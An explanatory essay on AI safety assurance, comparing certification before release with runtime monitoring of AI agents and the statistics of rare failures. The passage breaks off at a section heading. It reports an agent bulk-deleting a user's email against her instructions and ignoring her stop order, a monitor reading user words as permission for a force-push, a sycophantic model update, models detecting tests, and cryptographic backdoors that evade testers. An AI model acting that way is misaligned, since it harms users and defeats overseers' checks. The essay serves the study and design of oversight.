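# Runtime control of advanced AI systems compared with certification before release

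## What a certificate states and what runtime control does

People can establish that an AI system is safe enough to use in two broad ways. They can test it before release and record the result, as aviation regulators do with a new type of aircraft, or they can watch it while it works and step in when it does something harmful. How much each method can guarantee now matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots, often work as agents. An agent receives a goal, picks its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account.

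A company might install an agent to read its shared files, sort staff email and draft replies. The agent could save people hours a week, but it could also send the payroll file to a stranger.

### Testing the agent before release

Two rounds of testing usually come first. The developer of the underlying language model runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behaviour before users get it. Outsiders sometimes test the models too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, Tech Policy Press reported, and the nonprofit evaluator METR gets early access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic. But customers mostly have to trust the results developers report about their own models, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who has founded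 an institute to press for independent audits.

Those tests cover the model, and a second round covers the product built on it, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. One scheme for this is AIUC-1, which a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the steps from an accredited auditor's perspective. The parties first agree which agents to assess. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help to close them. Then they attack the agent, trying to make it leak data, misuse its tools or follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. For the email agent, a tester might send a message with a hidden line telling it to forward the payroll file. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and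 decides whether the agent conforms. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

A certificate is a recorded finding by a developer, auditor or regulator that a system met stated criteria in past tests. A carefully written certificate for the email agent would list the versions of the agent and its underlying model, the criteria (say, that none of 500 planted instructions made the agent send a file outside the company) and the date of the tests. It would also define the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, tools, users and conditions the certificate is meant to cover. For example, the envelope might include drafting replies but not sending them without a person's approval.

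Real certificates can be much vaguer. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify and with which tools and data flows. Zeltser warns buyers that a scope as loose as "the agent" usually leaves out what they will actually use. AIUC's independence is also in question, because it writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Its founders answer that AIUC itself would suffer losses on certified agents. This gives it a real incentive to certify carefully, but only against the kinds of harm that the insurance covers.

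An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. A certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, lasts three years with yearly surveillance audits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. ISO 42001 covers the management system, not any particular agent, so a company could swap the model inside its email agent several times and still hold a valid certificate.

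### Watching the agent at work

A runtime monitor is software, or people, inspecting a system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions while the system is working. An intervention is any step that blocks, changes, pauses or undoes what the system does, or that withdraws the system. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the basic loop that connects the two. The monitor observes an event, adds it to the record of the run and checks that record against each safety rule. If the run has broken a rule, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the action or calls a person. If the check is inconclusive, the monitor advances a counter and continues.

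A working example is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes auto mode as the product's default setting. A coding agent has much the same reach as the email agent, with access to files, commands and the network. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs.

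The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot sway the classifier, and the contents of files and web pages, which could contain text planted by an attacker. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass with step-by-step reasoning re-examines whatever the first one flags. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to the user. If there is no user, it ends the process. A monitor of this design would probably stop the email agent from sending the payroll file to an outside address, because nobody had asked for it to be sent there.

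A monitor's accuracy is described by its detection rate, the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's saved history. Anthropic does not recommend the feature as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, although users accept 93% of manual permission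 requests.

Runtime control means a runtime monitor combined with the power to intervene in time, and the timing determines what it can prevent. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, and that faster review might eventually allow checks before an action takes effect. The current delay is short enough to withdraw a misbehaving agent before its next job but too long to stop it from sending an email.

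An operator can see what an agent is doing and still be unable to stop it. In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that Yue ordered it to stop from her phone, without effect, and could intervene only after running to the computer that hosted it.

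### Control and oversight

The terminology in this area is confused, and the confusion carries over into laws that require "human oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a clearer distinction. Control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, as when a sandbox keeps the email agent away from payroll. Oversight, such as a monthly review of the agent's logs, either comes after the fact or belongs to management and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones.

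Most of what goes into a certificate is oversight. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and pre-deployment audits as preventive oversight, and they add that such oversight ultimately needs control. An audit that finds a flaw in an email agent doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it or refuses to release the agent.

Runtime control is narrower than their "control" because it excludes safeguards that developers build in beforehand, such as safety training. It is also broader because it includes some things they would call oversight, such as an alarm that summons a person or the reversal of a bad action, provided the response comes soon enough to prevent lasting harm. Banks, for example, sometimes catch a fraudulent payment late but still recover the money.

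Manheim and Homewood suggest rating such arrangements roughly by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose that 95% of the email agent's harmful actions pass through the monitor, that the monitor flags 83% of those, and that the intervention works 90% of the time. Then the company stops about 71% of the harmful actions (0.95 × 0.83 × 0.9). The 95% and 90% figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a good detection rate alone is not enough to establish that an arrangement works well.

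### Passed, safe now, safe later

People tend to conflate three claims when they discuss certified AI. The first is that the system passed its tests, which is a statement about the past and stays true if the testers were honest and competent.

The second claim is that the system is safe now. This follows from the first only if the system is still the one the testers examined, the tests resembled its present use, and it behaves in use as it did under test. In Yue's case, the tests did not resemble the later use. The agent had handled a small "toy inbox" for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and Yue admitted to having grown overconfident. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to fit the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. The agent lost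 the instruction to wait during compaction, as Yue explained in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Distribution shift is the researchers' term for such a difference between the inputs or conditions of the test and those met in use.

The third claim, that the system will stay safe, depends on assumptions about tools, users and attackers that do not exist yet. Runtime control does not guarantee this either, because monitors also rest on assumptions. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on an adult passenger who can take over. The plan fails when the owner uses the car to transport children, even though the car itself has not changed.

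Some proposals try to keep a certificate current. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) treats permission to operate as a continuing state, which the issuer can suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, a flaw in the evidence or a change in the regulator's thresholds. This brings the certificate closer to a claim about the present, but it depends on monitoring, because somebody has to notice the incident or the change.

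### The two positions

Some argue that nobody should release an advanced AI system until independent tests show that its risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a US agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In an essay quoted by Coin Insider, he writes that the release of models that fall short should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, notes that governments already manage risk this way in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The case is strongest where harm is irreversible, as in a pandemic. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot see, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Even where the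 developer keeps the model on its own servers, runtime control depends on its willingness to switch off a product that customers rely on and pay for, whereas refusing to release the model in the first place is easy and certain to work.

The other camp holds that tests show only how a system behaved in the past, and that controlling its present behaviour requires continuous observation and the power to stop it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes much of this case in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). An agent may take on any task, with any tool, in any setting, and Stoica asks how a certifier could predict what it will do with a tool invented after the test. Societies license doctors and drivers, and then hold them accountable for what they do. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy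 (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, as data shift and users adapt. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned agent, one that reliably pursues what people intend, needs limits on its authority, because authority is a property of the deployment rather than the model. On this view, the email agent's certificate is useful on the day the agent is deployed and becomes less useful each month after.

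Almost nobody defends either position in its pure form. Stoica keeps testing and certification as a baseline, and much of what he proposes (liability, incident disclosure, independent assessment) is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, though none of these measures involves an off switch. Amodei also asks for prompt incident reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary testing up to 30 days before release and make it formal once the tests prove "effective and robust", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says developers should halt deployment, or recall a released model, if its risk remains unacceptable after further safeguards. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of agent validation methods, says runtime assurance is a necessary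 layer but can't replace the other evidence.

So most authors want both, but they disagree about how far each can be relied on. Much of that disagreement depends on which failures worry them. Someone who fears a single irreversible act will rely more on the test before release, while someone who expects many smaller failures in conditions no tester imagined will rely more on the monitor. The email agent could produce either kind of failure.

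### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proofs can show the limits of what a given number of tests, or a monitor watching a system run, could ever establish, but they don't show whether a real system meets their assumptions. Experiments can show whether good test results carry over to ordinary use, including for models with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested. Experiments can also measure monitors' detection and false alarm rates, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers thought to include.

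Incidents at AI companies prove that a failure is possible and show how quickly people reacted. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. Decades of records on certified cars, aircraft and medical products show what happened to certificates when products changed or manufacturers cut corners. The comparison is limited because an AI system can choose its own next task and these products cannot. Laws and proposals show what governments are prepared to require, but not whether those requirements work.

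## What passing a test proves about rare failures

Even if the email agent, its tools and its users all stay exactly as they were on the day of the test, an agent that passed every test may still have failures too rare to have shown up. How common such failures could plausibly be depends mostly on how many tests the agent passed.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one trial, and let the trials be independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies:

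(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The imaginary certificate for the email agent recorded 500 planted instructions, none of which worked. The agent could still fall for one in every 167. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. That may be fine for a tool with a few hundred users, but a product that handles 100 million requests a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day. The true number might also be zero, since the test results are consistent with both. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

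The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If a system's true failure rate is above the bound that a test with no failures would give, there is less than a 1 in 20 chance that the system will complete the test without a failure.

### Testing aircraft software for a million years

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend such targets as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

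It is hard to check by testing that a system meets a target for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

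Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried extrapolating from how much six programs improved as programmers fixed their bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. It would take that long because testers tend to find the frequent bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester will probably never encounter a given one of these faults, but in a product with enough users, such faults will keep causing errors.

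Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. An agent that handles separate requests is closer to this case than a flight controller is, and its developer can test many copies at once.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But they add that the doubt then moves to the simulator and to the "oracle", the software or person that decides whether each result was correct. Judging agents' results is hard because harmful actions can look ordinary. Suppose an automated grader misses 17% of failures, as Anthropic's auto-mode classifier did with real cases of overstepping.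 If it misses them at random, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 apparently clean tests rises from 3 to 3.6 in 10,000. If it never recognises one kind of failure, more tests won't help detect that kind.

### An even chance of another clean run

An operator may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper answers this for an observer who starts with almost no opinion. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that the observer initially treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the high rates look unlikely, and the observer's belief in each rate is now proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all these rates gives:

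P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. It has a 90% chance of running another 111 hours without failure, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running another million. The same starting assumption also gives the rule of three, so the two results describe the same evidence in different ways.

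Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. So they asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, from 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their worked examples, the observer had to start out believing the chance was already 46% or 50%, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

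### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

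That calculation assumes a perfect record, which makes the test easier. If the fleet's death rate were similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing that the fleet's rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" before release.

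Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). This is very close to RAND's lower figure, but Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, not by testing before release. It presumably changed its software many times along the way, so the miles weren't all driven by the same system.

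The record on serious crashes is already strong. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, or roughly three crashes where about 50 were expected. That comparison does not count deaths separately. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

A clean record can mean little when few failures were likely anyway. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes over miles in which an average human driver would have had about 1.2. But that driver would also have about a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of covering those miles without a serious crash.

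### A statistical certificate for AI

Laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe, but don't set a maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate based on such a rate. Its example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images.

A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl regard this as a political decision, like setting a speed limit, that engineers cannot make alone. With input from developers, the authority also defines the disturbances that the certificate will cover, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For the brake, they use the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours and divide this allowance among the disturbances according to how often drivers encounter each one.

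The developer then takes a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly. For each image, a method called RoMA generates many randomly altered copies and records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescales them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension called gRoMA averages the estimates over all the images. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. The network passes if the total is no higher than the acceptable rate.

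After release, the certified failure rate becomes the "baseline" for a runtime monitor. Levy and Perl don't give a formula for turning it into an alarm threshold, but one natural reading is that the monitor uses it to judge how many failures are too many. If the certificate is right, a fleet that has driven a million hours had only a one in 1,000 chance of even one failure, so a single confirmed failure should put the certificate in doubt. But a monitor that waits for a failure acts too late to prevent the harm it causes. Levy and Perl do describe another trigger, which is conditions leaving the certified range, for example in extreme weather. The monitor then switches the car to a fallback, a simple manoeuvre that minimises risk. To do this, the monitor has to recognise unfamiliar conditions, and the failure rate doesn't help with that.

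### How many tests would the certificate need?

Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate in advance the sample size needed for a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true average exceeds the average of n samples by more than a margin m is at most e^(−2nm²). Even if every estimate is zero, the margin can be no more than one in a billion. At 99% confidence, this requires n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years.

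The zero-failure formula behind the rule of three requires only 4.6/p trials, or about 4.6 billion. They would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

| Failure rate to rule out (99% confidence) | Clean trials, zero-failure bound | Samples, Hoeffding's inequality | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion | 100 |
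| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality covers any quantity between 0 and 1, however much that quantity varies. It doesn't use the fact that rare failures produce very little variation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and might force developers to abandon networks that are safe enough. A certifier could avoid most of the problem by testing one random disturbance of each random image and counting the failures, which would also remove the need for a bell curve.

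The smaller figure is still too low for the brake, because the acceptable failure rate is per hour and the test measures errors per image. A camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If any one misread image could cause a failure, the system would have to read about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ test images without an error, which would take about five years at a million images a second. A real braking system probably combines several images before acting, which would help, but someone would then have to test the combination.

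RoMA avoids all this counting by using a bell curve to estimate the chance of failures that don't appear in its sample. This is also the weakest part of the scheme. One in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and a sample of ordinary size contains nothing that far out. Levy and Perl cite checks in which RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small aviation networks, and within 0.17 percentage points for typing errors fed to a language model. These are good results for failure rates of a few per cent, but an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also concede that scores from language models often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee doesn't hold.

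Aviation is weaker evidence than some claim that regulators can verify numerical limits for very complex systems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one in a billion target excluded software faults. The aviation software guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence, and relied on good development practice instead. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

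### Evidence that can stretch a test further

A developer's track record may add confidence. If the same method has produced n successful products and no failures, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use. Eight successes out of eight give 90%. That is useful, but it leaves a 10% chance of failure and assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. Measuring how similar a new language model is to the last one seems at least as hard.

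Testers can also concentrate on the situations where failure is most likely. Suppose that 1% of the email agent's work involves messages from strangers that contain instructions, and that every payroll leak starts with one of these. Then 10,000 clean tests on such messages limit the failure rate to 3 in 10,000 within that 1%, and to 3 in a million overall, a hundredfold improvement for the same number of tests. But if such messages actually make up 5% of the work, the overall limit should be five times higher, and if leaks can also start elsewhere, these tests don't limit the overall rate.

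In mechanical engineering, a harsh test often covers milder conditions too. For example, a beam that holds twice the normal load will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is usually not true of software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. An agent that resists 500 clever attacks could still forward the payroll file because of an oddly formatted address.

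Redundancy could bring the biggest improvement. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. Suppose each version errs once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, two versions will err on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the chance of a failure in any given hour is then about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

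Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, as Butler and Finelli recount. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Littlewood and Strigini still think that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

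Testers also cannot easily confirm that two safeguards are independent enough. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about 1,000 times more often than independence would predict. A 100-year test of the system would most likely show no joint failures.

This matters for runtime control because a monitor is also a redundant safeguard. If an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000 and its monitor misses one harmful action in 100, harm gets through in one task in 100,000. The calculation holds only if the monitor catches the agent's real harmful actions as reliably as it caught the sample ones used to test it.

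A designer can also avoid needing any single program to be extremely reliable. Under draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant had to get the rest of its safety from separate mechanisms.

### Dependent tests and repeated attempts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a large test suite often contains far fewer of these than its size suggests. A tester might write 100 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the agent always passes or fails all versions of a scenario together, the 10,000 tests contain as much information as 100, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the results within each scenario raises the bound to about 0.33%, because the standard correction from survey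 statistics reduces the 10,000 tests to about 920 effective trials.

Retesting a system until it passes also makes the pass weaker evidence of safety. A system that fails on average 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. If its developer makes ten attempts, each with fresh questions, the chance of at least one clean run is 40%, and with 14 attempts it is slightly better than even. A certificate that reports only the final run would not show how many attempts it took.

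Correcting for multiple attempts takes a manageable amount of extra testing if everyone knows the number of attempts in advance. To keep the overall error at 5% across ten attempts, the certifier can limit the error to 0.5% on each, which raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n. The developer then needs about 77% more tests per attempt to reach the original bound. This works only if the developer discloses every attempt, including those it ran privately before calling the auditor.

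When a system fails a test, the developer will usually change it before trying again, so the next run tests a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so earlier clean results are evidence about the changed system only to the extent that the tester has reason to trust the fix. Reusing the old questions provides even weaker evidence, because the developer may have fixed those exact cases and little else.

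### What a clean test does establish

Testing works well when the failure rate it has to rule out is only moderately low. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a self-driving fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers. The 100-car fleet in their example could drive that far in two months.

The bound holds whatever the cause of failure, provided the trials are independent, the grading is accurate, the inputs come from the same mix as real use and the certificate counts every attempt. The testers don't need to understand how the model works or guess how it might go wrong, because failures from a flaw nobody imagined still count towards the failure rate. This is an advantage over an inspection that looks for known problems. But the bound doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs. Someone who finds one message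 that fools the email agent can send it to every customer, and Levy and Perl exclude such attacks from their certificate.

How useful the bound is depends on how often people use the system and how much harm a failure does. At a rate of 3 failures in 10,000 emails, a company whose agent handles 200 emails a day would face at most about 22 failures a year. The certificate is good enough if a failure means a clumsy draft that an employee has to rewrite. But if a failure means sending the payroll file to a stranger, the company needs either a much longer test or something that stops the email before it leaves.

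## When behaviour can change after the test

A longer test helps only if the agent later meets the same mix of tasks and responds to them in the same way. Otherwise, 10,000 tests without a failure still put an upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions, but they are weak evidence about the failure rate in use.

### Why behaviour changes

An agent's behaviour can change after its test because of new inputs, new tools or memory, updates, outside attackers, or the model's response to signs of being tested.

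New inputs are the most ordinary reason a system behaves differently after testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people use general-purpose models in so many ways that testers can't anticipate every failure. Summer Yue's agent had this problem when it moved from a toy inbox to a real one.

Many agents now keep notes about their users between sessions, and these notes can change how the agents behave. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories of the user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of the critical tool settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. For example, a model might choose a quick check over a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.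 The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so it is probably smaller in ordinary use. But a certifier who tests the email agent with an empty memory would not see the effect.

New tools add settings that can go wrong in the same way. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as susceptible. They then produced the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

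An update can change a model's behaviour for every user at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's evaluations had missed the problem and that the company went ahead because trials with users had gone well. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

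Outsiders often can't tell whether a certificate still describes the product they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the provider was serving the model described in its safety reports. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its underlying model. A provider can also change how a product behaves without changing the model, by altering its standing instructions, safety classifier or tools. Because Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, they could show that outsiders can't rule out unannounced changes, but not how often such changes happen.

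Some attackers also plant text in an agent's memory that has no effect until a later session, as *DriftGuard* (2026) describes. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as some cars did in emissions tests. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should now routinely allow for this possibility.

### A hidden condition that tests rarely meet

Most of these causes fit one model, in which an agent is more likely to fail under a condition that the tester can't see. Let ε be the share of tests in which the condition holds, δ the share of tasks after release in which it holds, and L the amount by which it raises the chance of failure.

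For example, suppose the email agent never fails when its memory is short, but fails half the time when its memory is very long. Memories that long occur in one test in 100,000 but in one real task in five, so the agent fails in 10% of real tasks. In 10,000 tests it would fail 0.05 times on average, which gives it a 95% chance of a perfect score. Applying the rule of three to that score would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the real rate is more than 300 times higher.

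No cleverer analysis of the same results can fix this. Compare the flawed agent with one that is identical except that long memories don't affect it. Their failure rates in use differ by δL. Unless at least one test meets the condition, the two agents produce the same results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. That estimate must be wrong by at least half of δL for one of them. The chance that none of m random tests meets the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. A textbook form of this argument, Le Cam's two-point method, uses a slightly more cautious constant and gives:

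worst-case expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

When mε is at most 1/6, the right-hand side is at least 5/24 (about 21%) of δL. In the example it is about 2.3 percentage points. The size of the error depends on how common the condition is in use, and the chance of discovering it depends on how common the condition is in tests.

Random tests eventually meet the condition, after 1/ε tests on average. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of meeting it takes about 3/ε tests, or 300,000 in the example. But the tester doesn't know ε, and so can't tell when to stop.

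A tester could instead choose each question based on earlier answers. This often helps in practice, but not in the worst case. Suppose the condition is scattered over the possible inputs without any pattern. Every question then has the same chance ε of meeting it, and the chance that at least one of m questions meets it is at most mε. The worst-case error is at least (εL / 4)(1 − mε). The error is small when ε is small, because a condition scattered in this way is as rare in use as it is in tests.

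A model that gets past a clever tester can do serious damage only if someone can deliberately bring about the condition under which it fails. Cryptography shows that this is possible in principle. A model could contain a check that people with a secret key can easily make inputs to pass, while everyone else has to guess. A tester without the key, using any realistic amount of computing, could not tell a safe model from one that fails on every real task. The proof relies on the standard but unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. It also requires that testers cannot run the check themselves, because then they could make inputs that pass it too.

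These results all describe models built to be as hard to test as possible. They also assume that the flaw leaves no trace in behaviour while the condition is absent, but many real flaws probably do. An agent that fails with very long memories may already perform slightly worse with fairly long ones, and a good tester could notice the trend.

### What access to the model's internals would change

A tester with access to the model's internals can look for the hidden condition directly, usually with a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes as it works. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the tasks in which the condition holds and 10% of the rest. If it flags 26% of all tasks, the condition must hold in about (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%, of them.

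How rare the condition was in tests no longer matters. The number of tasks needed grows with 1/(J²e²), where J is the gap between the probe's two rates (0.8 here) and e is the acceptable error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 29,000 tasks would be enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

But those tasks have to come from real use, so the probe is a kind of runtime monitor. Somebody also has to measure the probe's two error rates, which requires known examples of the condition, and find out how much harm the condition does.

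*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a related family of silent failures. Certificates based only on a model's sampled predictions can't rule these failures out before conditions change, but this limit doesn't apply to monitors that read the model's internals. If a vendor sells access to a model without revealing its internals, someone with access to them would have to do the certification, for example in an audit at the vendor.

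### An attacker who waits for the certificate

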